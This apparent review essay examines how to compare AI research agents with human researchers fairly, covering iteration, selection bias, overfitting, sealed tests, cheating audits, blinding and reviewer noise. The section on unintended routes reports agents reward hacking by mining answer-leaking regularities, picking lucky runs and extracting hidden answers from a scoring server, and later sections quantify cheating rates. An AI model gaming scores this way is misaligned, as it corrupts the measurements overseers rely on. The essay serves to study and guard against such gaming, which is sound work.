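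Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in one day and 81.7% in 8.7 days. An agent that keeps improving for that long would probably have a longer horizon than the models METR tested, but nobody can calculate that horizon from these runs because Prime Intellect had no estimate of what the human progress cost. Prime Intellect did compare the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of generated text. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on all three, so their lead over the other models doesn't depend on which resource was matched. A comparison with people could report its results the same way.

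A new record is hard to interpret without knowing the budget behind it, as an earlier round shows. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), published in May, agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. They used about 14,000 chip-hours and 10,000 runs, and staff intervened about 100 times. The agents could also read the human contestants' submissions. When Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. The record shows what agents can add to published human work with a lot of compute, but not how they would perform against people with the same resources.

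### Human ideas against teams of agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, compares agents with people on alignment research. It covers ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. For each failure, the task was to find a training method that makes a small open model behave better.

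Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 has closed 75% of its gap. The overall score is the geometric mean over the benchmarks, so uneven results lower it. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved or significantly damages the model's general abilities.

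For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress. Four other agents had already surveyed the literature for them. Each research agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received its score and tried again. The agents shared their results and code, and together they usually tested at least 150 methods per failure.

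The human arm had 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times. The researchers never saw a score that they could use to improve their ideas.

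| | One human idea | Agents working on one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 8 hours | up to 48 hours |
| Working hours | up to 8 | up to 240 |
| Wages or model fees | up to $1,200 | up to about $960 |
| Scores received along the way | none | about 150 |

A single human idea costs roughly as much as a whole team of agents if we exclude chips, the literature survey and the automated checks, but everything else differs greatly between the two.

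The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception they closed 85% on average over several runs, while the six human ideas closed 20% on average, according to Anthropic's summary. The best agent method was only 20% better than the best human idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours.

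### Iteration, selection and ability

Most of the difference between 85% and 20% comes from comparing the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The 85% averages only the best method from each run, whereas the 20% averages every human idea on deception. The best human idea closed about 71% of the gap if "20% better" means a ratio (85/1.2), or 65% if it means percentage points. It therefore beat the average human idea by about 45 to 51 points, while the agents' best methods beat it by only 14 to 20.

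Comparing the agents' best method with the humans' best doesn't fully correct for selection, because the agents' best comes from about 150 methods and the humans' from six. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the highest of many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. If 150 equally good methods each had a score with a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The real methods weren't equally good, so the bias is probably smaller, but it could account for part of a lead of 14 to 20 points.

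Iteration must explain some of the remaining difference. An agent could see that its method had scored zero on a benchmark and repair it, but a researcher could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. Researchers might have fixed some of these ideas after one or two test runs. The researcher who wrote the best human proposal on deception described its training settings as "starting values to tune" but had no chance to tune them.

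The time limit can also change who wins. On the four failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. If they had stopped after eight hours, the longest a person could spend on an idea, the best human idea would have won on at least one of the four.

The agents' scores also come from the benchmarks they had been trying to improve on. The agents never saw the test examples, and their top-ranked methods beat the untrained model on a separate held-out benchmark for all ten failures. This is good evidence that the methods work, but it doesn't show by how much they would beat the human ideas on a test that neither side had worked towards.

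In another experiment in the study, Chen and colleagues started 30 new agent runs from the 30 human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. With the same opportunity to iterate, both groups reached similar scores, which suggests that lack of iteration held the human ideas back more than their quality did.

The evidence is limited, because agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, and both groups had read the same literature survey. Chen and colleagues also compared teams of five agents on jailbreaks, giving them no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each agent, with seven runs of each kind. The results were again similar. Teams with five different ideas explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team ended up focusing on similar methods. Starting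 ideas may make little difference when agents converge on similar methods anyway.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is plausible for problems like these, where a score arrives after half an hour. But the experiment didn't test researchers who read the results and redirect the agents during a run, which is when guidance would probably be most useful.

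They are more careful about the main comparison because the human researchers couldn't iterate. They treat it "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that people at leading AI companies may have better incentives and more time and resources.

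### What a matched version would need

The study measured people without iteration and agents with it. Two very different situations would produce the same pair of results, as these hypothetical figures for deception show.

| | People, untested idea | People, after iterating | Agents, untested idea | Agents, after iterating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration explains the gap | 20% | 85% | 20% | 85% |
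| Ability explains the gap | 20% | 30% | 75% | 85% |

Measuring the two missing conditions would distinguish these situations. Agents without feedback would be cheap to add. If each agent worked for eight hours on one proposal and submitted it without seeing a score, 30 proposals would cost about $960 in model fees (30 proposals × 8 hours × $4 per hour). Investigators could compare the average of these proposals directly with the average of the 30 human ideas.

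People with feedback would be expensive. A team of five researchers working 48 hours each would cost $36,000 in wages for a single failure, nearly 40 times as much as the agents. For a fair comparison with the agent teams, the investigators would have to

- give the researchers the same chips, literature survey, scoring system and shared record of results;
- allow both sides the same number of scored submissions;
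- have each side name one final method by a rule fixed in advance, then retrain and rescore it;
- compare the final methods on a held-out benchmark, using several teams on each side.

With 150 submissions in 240 working hours, the researchers would have to submit one every 1.6 hours, so they would probably have to work like agents, testing many small changes. A limit of 20 would give them 12 hours for each. Agents would lose much of their advantage in speed, but the comparison would better measure how well each side chooses its experiments. A laboratory that wants to know which side to pay for would still need a version with equal total cost, in which $36,000 would buy 9,000 agent-hours, excluding the cost of chips.

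## Scoring by a metric and checking that the gain is real

If a research problem has a numerical score, a program can apply the same rule to every attempt. Investigators then need no judges and can easily repeat tests. They can score an old method on new data, or train the winning model ten more times to see whether its first result was luck.

A higher score doesn't always mean better research. The score is a proxy for what the investigators care about, contestants can use repeated submissions to tune their work to the test, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

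### How scores mislead

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours on one chip to train a small language model for a single benchmark, then compared the results with the versions that the models' developers had trained for general use. On a benchmark of function calling (writing correct requests to software tools), an agent built on GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google's team was trying to build a model that could do many other things as well, so only the agent was aiming specifically for a high score on this benchmark. On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, the best agent scored 23.2% and the developers' versions scored 51.1%.

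Each score also gives a contestant some information about the test data, even if the data stay hidden. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's result on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent worked with data from six models and received its average prediction error after each try. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. But the agent had overfitted its method to those six models, and on a seventh, whose results it never saw, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00.

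Statisticians have worked out how much test data is needed to prevent this. If contestants choose all their submissions in advance, the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If each submission can depend on earlier scores, it grows with the square root in the worst case. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions requires about twice as much test data in the first case and up to ten times as much in the second.

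A leaderboard that reports only new records is safer, but Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can fail when there are many criteria, because an entry can then be best in many ways. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions designed to exploit the feedback. When the feedback included results on separate tasks, their entry ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. When the feedback showed only record overall scores, this happened in 49% of trials. Ordinary contestants don't try to exploit feedback this way, and an earlier analysis of more than 100 Kaggle data-science competitions found little serious overfitting. Agents that submit hundreds of methods may overfit more than ordinary contestants but less than these attacks.

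Noise can produce an apparent winner even if nobody tunes anything. If every method answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run and the test has 500 questions, the standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores will on average be 2.51 standard errors above the mean, at about 75%.

| Equally good methods tried | Expected best score |
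|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 73.2% |
| 100 | 75.1% |
| 1,000 | 76.6% |

Similar methods tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the bias smaller. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 is 3.6 points too high instead of 5.1.

Real methods also differ in quality, so the winner is usually both better and luckier than the others. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring of 100 methods will appear 7.1 points better than the average method, but half of that lead will be due to noise.

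An agent described in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) trained a model to follow instructions. The model scored 0.473 before training. After training, it scored 0.52 on a quick test with 50 prompts, but the standard error was 0.07. The gain disappeared when the agent used the full set of 541 prompts, which lowered the standard error to 0.021.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which compares agents and people on a problem in alignment research. The problem is how a weak supervisor can train a more capable model, as people may one day have to do. A small language model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The labels are meant to bring out abilities the stronger model already has, so that it outperforms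 the small one.

Burns and colleagues introduced the measure of success in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They called it the performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the wrong labels did no harm.

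Dividing by the gap magnifies noise. In this example, 5.1 points of luck would add 0.26 to the PGR, so a method that recovers half the gap would appear to recover three quarters.

Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the openly available Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. For the human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the labels the teacher was most confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on a similar task with OpenAI's models, so 0.23 isn't unusually low.

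The other side was nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own computing environment. They shared findings and code, and they had the study's implementations of the baseline methods, so they could start from the human result. The agents proposed ideas, trained models and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. Model usage and training cost about $18,000.

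One of the agents' methods scored 0.75. It kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the patterns in the strong model's internal representations. Wen and colleagues write that some directions they had expected to fail also worked for the agents.

The agents had some human help. Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas but still reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Clark, in *Import AI 454*, calls choosing directions the only meaningful role people played in the research, but people also chose the problem and built the tests.

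The two sides may have cost about the same. If the two authors worked eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's August study paid its human participants, their time would have cost 2 × 7 × 8 × $150 = $16,800, excluding chips. But they would have worked only 112 hours, about one seventh of the agents' 800.

### Transfer to new data and a production model

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They could adjust only the methods' settings. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. This second method relied on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

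They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect vanished in production, and Anthropic's summary also says the trial used the most effective method. But Wen and colleagues say the method had scored 0.78, not 0.97. They suspect that their way of obtaining the production model's preferences was too simple. One trial with such a small, noisy result can't show whether the agents' methods work at that scale.

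Even if a method worked on every dataset, that would be only indirect evidence that it could help supervise very capable AI. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate a weak model's errors. Today's models have also learned from text written by capable people, which may make their abilities unusually easy to bring out.

### Scores gained by unintended routes

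Reward hacking means raising the score in a way the task's designers did not intend, without doing the research. Agents in the weak-to-strong study did this in several ways. They found regularities in the data that revealed the right answers, which made the teacher's labels and the student's abilities irrelevant. They repeatedly selected lucky training runs and built on them. They extracted information about hidden answers from the scoring server, and on coding tasks they found a direct way to check the answers.

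None of the authors had predicted these routes, and when they closed some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic writes that it detected and disqualified entries of this kind.

The usual check on separate test data would not have caught every method that exploited regularities in the data. Wen and colleagues used both ordinary test data and test data that was harder or came from a different source. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited regularities did well on both kinds, presumably because both contained the same regularities. Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit. They conclude that researchers should test agents' ideas on entirely held-out datasets.

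### What the comparison supports

The score of 0.97 is too high an estimate of how well the best method works. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods.

Still, luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 0.74 over the human baseline. In the example with 500 questions and a 20-point gap, picking the best of 1,000 equally good methods would add only 0.33 by chance. Building on one lucky run after another could add more, but the resulting method should then have failed on new tasks. Instead, a method that the agents had developed on chat data reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics, which is better evidence of a real gain than the original 0.97.

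The study is therefore evidence that, on at least one problem, agents with a clear score and a lot of feedback can find a method much better than four tuned methods from the literature. The method they found also carried over to at least one other kind of task. Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and doesn't present the agents as general-purpose alignment scientists.

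The comparison is much weaker evidence about how agents compare with human researchers. The agents were free to invent methods, while the two people tuned existing ones. A researcher skilled at inventing methods might have done much better than 0.23 in the same week. The human arm was also just one pair of people working on one problem.

The two people were also authors, and their knowledge of the problem probably helped the baseline. But authors have less reason than outside contestants to keep improving a baseline that their own system is supposed to beat. Recruiting independent researchers, letting them invent methods and paying them for good results would remove this conflict.

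### A sealed test and fresh runs

A sealed test is a held-out test that nobody uses until both sides have finished. Investigators need at least three separate datasets: one for developing methods, one for choosing the final method and one for the sealed test. Each side names one final method and hands over its code. Someone outside both teams then scores the two methods once, and the investigators report the result whatever it is.

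*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping the scoring fixed and hidden also helps the search. On 30 Kaggle competitions, an agent that scored its own work on changing subsets of the data stopped improving after a day. With fixed data and hidden answers, it ranked 13 percentile points higher among the human contestants after 24 hours and 18 points higher after 72. Choosing the final method on fresh data instead of the data used for the search made little further difference. In this case, noisy and inconsistent scoring had done more damage than overfitting, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could become a problem with more computing.

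A held-out set stops being a sealed test once someone uses it to make a choice. In the August study, Chen and colleagues used a held-out benchmark to choose which of the agents' leading methods to test further, so they treated it as validation data for that choice and used a separate behavioural audit as the test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each one to validation data after a round of use. The extra sets also give investigators a replacement if a software fault spoils the first sealed test.

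At least one sealed dataset should come from a different source and be built by a different method, so that it doesn't share the regularities that agents may have exploited. It also has to be large enough to detect a real lead. With two methods near 70% accuracy, independent errors and 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a real lead of 3 points would often go undetected. With 5,000 questions, the standard error is 0.9 points.

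Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, separated selection from testing when they compared AI with human engineering. An AI system spent eight days rewriting the code of a research agent. It made 99 proposals and kept seven that improved results on a set of selection tasks. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final version on four external benchmarks that weren't used for selection. It matched or beat an agent that their company's engineers had developed over two years. The AI system's achievement still depended on human work, because the engineers' agent had proposed the rewrites.

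Investigators should also retrain each side's final method with fresh random seeds, which set the chance choices made during training. They should average only the new runs, because the original score was used to select the method. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of ten new runs has a standard error of 0.95 points. METR did re-runs on the NanoGPT contest for the same purpose, and two models' apparent gains disappeared.

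Retraining with new seeds doesn't remove luck in the test questions, because a method that happens to suit the original 500 questions will keep its advantage in every rerun on them. Investigators therefore need to test the retrained models on the sealed data.

### The same audit for both sides

People exploit scores too. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) notes that researchers presumably report only the best of the many models they tried on a test set. The organisers of the search-engine contest described in *MS MARCO* (2021) limited submissions so that teams couldn't try minor variations until one scored well by chance, and they kept a record of every entry. Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked their methods against the correct answers many times, but they excluded their largest model and about half of their language tasks from these repeated checks.

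An audit that covers only the agents would therefore make the human scores look cleaner than they are. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, has a rule that investigators could apply to both sides. Auditors count an exploit attempt only if the agent took an action and its commands show the purpose. Written reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because models reveal very different amounts of it. The rule can therefore also be applied to people, who leave no such reasoning, as long as investigators record the commands they run.

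This rule counts an attempt even if the contestant later reverses it or the system blocks it, but it allows using public code. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each finding that counted. The audit lists eleven borderline cases separately so others can judge them differently.

Investigators can then report each side's cheating rate alongside its score. Srikanth and colleagues measured this on a separate set of tasks and found that the AI-improved agent reward-hacked in 32% of cases and the engineers' agent in 39%. The AI-improved agent's advantage on the benchmarks didn't come with more cheating on these tasks.

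### How to score a flagged attempt

The rule for scoring flagged attempts can change the result of the comparison. Suppose an agent tries 20 problems, solves eight honestly, fails on eight and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure (8/20), 50% if the investigators leave those attempts out (8/16) and 60% if they count them as successes (12/20). If people solve half of the problems, the agent does worse than, as well as or better than them, depending on the rule.

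METR (2026) found a much larger effect in June when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
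| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

*PostTrainBench* gives a flagged run the score of the untrained model. In a weak-to-strong study, the equivalent would be a PGR of 0. This rule suits a laboratory that wants to know how much usable research it would get, since it can't use a gain that came from cheating. But the rule may understate what the agent could have done honestly. Investigators who want to measure that ability can close the loophole and have both sides attempt a new problem of the same kind, provided the investigators commit to this before anyone sees the scores.

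## Judging open-ended research blind

When no program can score a research result, people have to judge it, and their grades may depend on who they think did the work. A judge who distrusts AI may mark down a good paper, and one who is impressed that a machine wrote a paper at all may overlook its faults. Blinding prevents this by not telling judges whether a human or an AI did the work.

### Three kinds of blinding

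Judges are blind if they don't know whether a person or an agent did the work. Investigators can try to blind judges whenever the output is a document, although judges may be able to tell from the document which one wrote it.

Participants are blind if they don't know which condition they are in. Researchers who work with an agent can't be blind, since they can see it, but people who carry out somebody else's plan can be if they don't know where the plan came from. Agents can also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In the conference-paper study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the experimenters told the agents how judges would grade them, partly because hiding a test from a capable model is getting harder.

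Analysts are blind if the arms are labelled only X and Y in the data until the analysis is finished. Somebody else first has to remove columns that would reveal which arm is which, such as token counts or wages. This takes little effort and is nearly always possible. Blind analysts can't choose exclusions, or rules for what counts as cheating, to help the side they favour.

### How a document reveals its author

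AI agents have recognisable writing habits. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers. Claude Code's papers averaged 4,023 words and 4.8 figures, and Kimi Code's 2,461 words and 0.8 figures. Codex phrased 28% of its titles as questions, while Kimi Code never did. A judge who had read a few of these papers might well be able to tell which agent wrote the next one.

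Investigators can normalise the documents by putting them all into one format and style. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, gave people and an AI system the same template for describing a research idea, then had a language model rewrite every idea in one style. Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts could tell the human and AI ideas apart only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But a small test can easily miss remaining clues to who wrote the ideas. With 20 guesses, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 28% to 72%. The AI ideas also remained longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ideas.

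Normalising removes tone, layout and favourite phrases, but it leaves habits of content, such as favouring certain kinds of experiment. It can also remove real differences in quality. If an agent's paper is hard to follow, rewriting it in clear prose hides a fault that matters to readers. One solution is to have some judges grade the originals for clarity and others grade the normalised versions on everything else.

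Investigators can test how well blinding worked by asking judges to guess who wrote each document after they have submitted their grades. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) included such a question. Six language models wrote research proposals based on literature published up to the end of 2025. Eleven reviewers graded 96 of these proposals and 96 human papers from 2026, with two reviews per document. The reviewers saw a title, an abstract and a structured summary, and could label each document a real paper, AI-generated or unclear.

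Reviewers chose "AI-generated" in 86% of the reviews of AI proposals and in 39% of the reviews of human papers. Both figures are needed because a reviewer who labeled everything AI-generated would catch every AI proposal. The difference, 47 percentage points, is a simple measure of leakage. It would be 0 if reviewers could not tell the two apart and 100 if they always could.

The choice of documents may explain part of the leak, since an abstract of a finished paper usually reports results and a proposal has none to report. Some of the suspicion about human papers may also have been justified. Zhong and colleagues note that some authors in 2026 write with a model's help.

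The reviewers gave the human papers an average overall rating of 49 out of 100 and the AI proposals 39. Their guesses can't show how much of this gap comes from prejudice, because finding a document weak may also lead a reviewer to guess that an AI wrote it. If judges take half a grade off any paper they believe is by an AI, leakage of 47 percentage points shifts the comparison by 0.47 × 0.5 = 0.24 grades, which is nearly half of a half-grade non-inferiority margin.

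Investigators can run a side experiment to measure how much judges mark down work they believe an AI wrote. They give the same papers to two groups of judges, tell one group that an AI wrote them and the other that a person did, and compare the grades. They should tell the judges the truth afterwards.

### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

In the 2024 study, 49 experts each proposed one new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as safety or mathematics. The AI system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews of the human ideas, the system's top-ranked ideas and a third set that Si picked from the system's output.

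On a scale from 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the AI ideas selected by the system 5.64, and the AI ideas selected by Si 5.81. Both AI sets scored significantly higher for novelty than the human ideas, whether Si and colleagues treated the review, the idea or the reviewer as the unit of analysis. For overall quality, the three sets averaged 4.68, 4.85 and 5.34 respectively.

The comparison was between selected AI ideas and fairly ordinary human ones. Of the 49 experts, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the experts placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on.

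The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested how well the ideas worked in practice. It randomly assigned ideas from the first study to researchers who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them. Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers then graded the papers and code blind, with four or five reviews per project.

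| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures beforehand but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

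The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would work and graded the idea on that basis. Afterwards they could see whether it did, and they noticed missing comparisons, poor metrics and high computing costs. The plans in some AI ideas had also impressed reviewers but proved too expensive. In six of the 24 AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Leaving out these six didn't change the conclusions.

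Luck in the first round of reviews could explain some of the fall, because ideas that get lucky grades tend to score lower next time. But the 24 AI ideas had scored at most about 0.6 points above the average of either AI set in the first study, and they fell by almost 2 points.

It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. They scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality when each of the 181 reviews counts as an independent observation, but no difference is significant when each idea counts once. The second analysis is the right one for a claim about ideas in general, because four reviews of the same project provide evidence about only one idea. Another 23 researchers started but did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons.

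Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so these scores don't show how good AI ideas are today. The studies do show that experts' grades for a proposal can be a poor guide to the finished research, since in most cases the scores before and after execution correlated only weakly. The same caution applies to *IdeaTaste*, where reviewers had to predict whether each proposal would succeed.

### How much judges disagree

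NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Committees that accepted papers at random would have disagreed on about 36%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

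*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports the 2021 repeat of the NeurIPS experiment, when the conference was much larger. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the review had been repeated. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ordinary reviews to estimate the same kind of noise at ICLR, another large conference, and its simulation for 2021 matches the NeurIPS figure.

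Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality on which reviewers agree (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). Personal opinion therefore accounts for about as much of the variation in scores as agreed quality does.

A study can cancel differences in leniency by giving every judge the same mix of human and agent papers. Personal opinion still adds to the variance of the estimated gap. In the earlier example with eight problems, three researchers and six agent runs per problem, the standard error was 0.219 if judges added no noise. With a variance of 1.27 for personal opinion, the standard error rises as follows.

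| Judges per paper | Reviews needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 216 | 0.273 |
| 6 | 432 | 0.248 |

The number of judges also matters, because some will like agents' work more than others. Suppose this preference varies among judges with a standard deviation of 0.4 grades. If the same three judges read all 72 papers, the standard error rises from 0.273 to 0.358. If twelve judges share the work, with three still reading each paper, it rises only to 0.296.

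Judges should submit their grades before they discuss a paper. The variances above imply that the average scores of two committees would have a correlation of about 0.75 if the three reviewers on each committee formed their opinions independently, but the observed correlation was 0.55. One likely reason is that reviewers on a committee influence one another, so three similar scores may contain little more information than one.

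Even judges who agree may be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. They compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later and found a correlation among rejected papers but none among accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure of value, but the result suggests that reviewers recognise weak work better than they rank good work. If agents and people both produce publishable papers, a comparison based on such scores could therefore miss a real difference between them.

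### When experts have to set the standard

Diagnostic studies face a similar problem when no biopsy or follow-up exists and the correct diagnosis has to come from experts who disagree. One solution is a majority vote by a panel. Another is adjudication, in which two experts read each case independently and a third settles their disagreements. Dropping disputed cases is a poor alternative because they are often the hardest.

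The people being tested shouldn't help to set the standard. Suppose three radiologists are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and their majority vote counts as the correct answer. Each radiologist then agrees with the majority 84% of the time, because their own vote helps to decide it. Software that is also right 80% of the time agrees with it only 74% of the time. A fair comparison scores both the software and the radiologist being tested against the other two radiologists, on cases where those two agree. Each then scores 76%.

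Adjudication works for factual questions about research, such as whether someone had already published the method. It makes less sense for a paper's overall merit, on which experts can reasonably differ, so investigators can instead average independent grades and report the spread. Who sets the standard still matters, especially if the judges have answered the same research question themselves.

### Shadow evaluations

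*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in August 2026, uses a method the team calls a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The agent can't find their answer online, and the judges have spent months on the problem.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether a language model's persona, its stable patterns of behaviour, can be divided into separate traits that can be controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about an alarm that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

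For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had $3,000 of credit for model use, extra credit for experiments and open internet access. The team stepped in three times: to fix a software fault, to grant an extra day when the drafts fell short of the agents' own standard, and to ask for clearer rewrites. One author of each original paper then filled in a conference review form.

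| | Persona paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The judges criticized the persona agent for picking its traits by hand and for measuring them in a way that was close to circular. It had trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. The TabPFN agent had tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the judge called "a huge leap". The alarm it recommended instead largely repeated published methods.

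Both judges were impressed by the literature reviews and by how the agents ran hundreds of hours of experiments. They also found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own first ideas. The agents failed later, when those hypotheses didn't work. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never returned to the search, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

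The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the first setup had caused the failures. This agent used a dataset with real changes in the data, while the first had relied mostly on artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small and, in the team's assessment, made no new contribution. This is some evidence that the failures weren't specific to one model or setup, though the repeat covered only one question.

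The two rejections are believable even though the judges weren't blind, because the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted the drafts either and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. But the result doesn't show how far agents are behind people. The judges didn't grade any human papers in the study, and NeurIPS typically rejects about three quarters of its submissions. The study also covered only two questions, and both models score well below the newest ones on the Terminal-Bench Science tasks.

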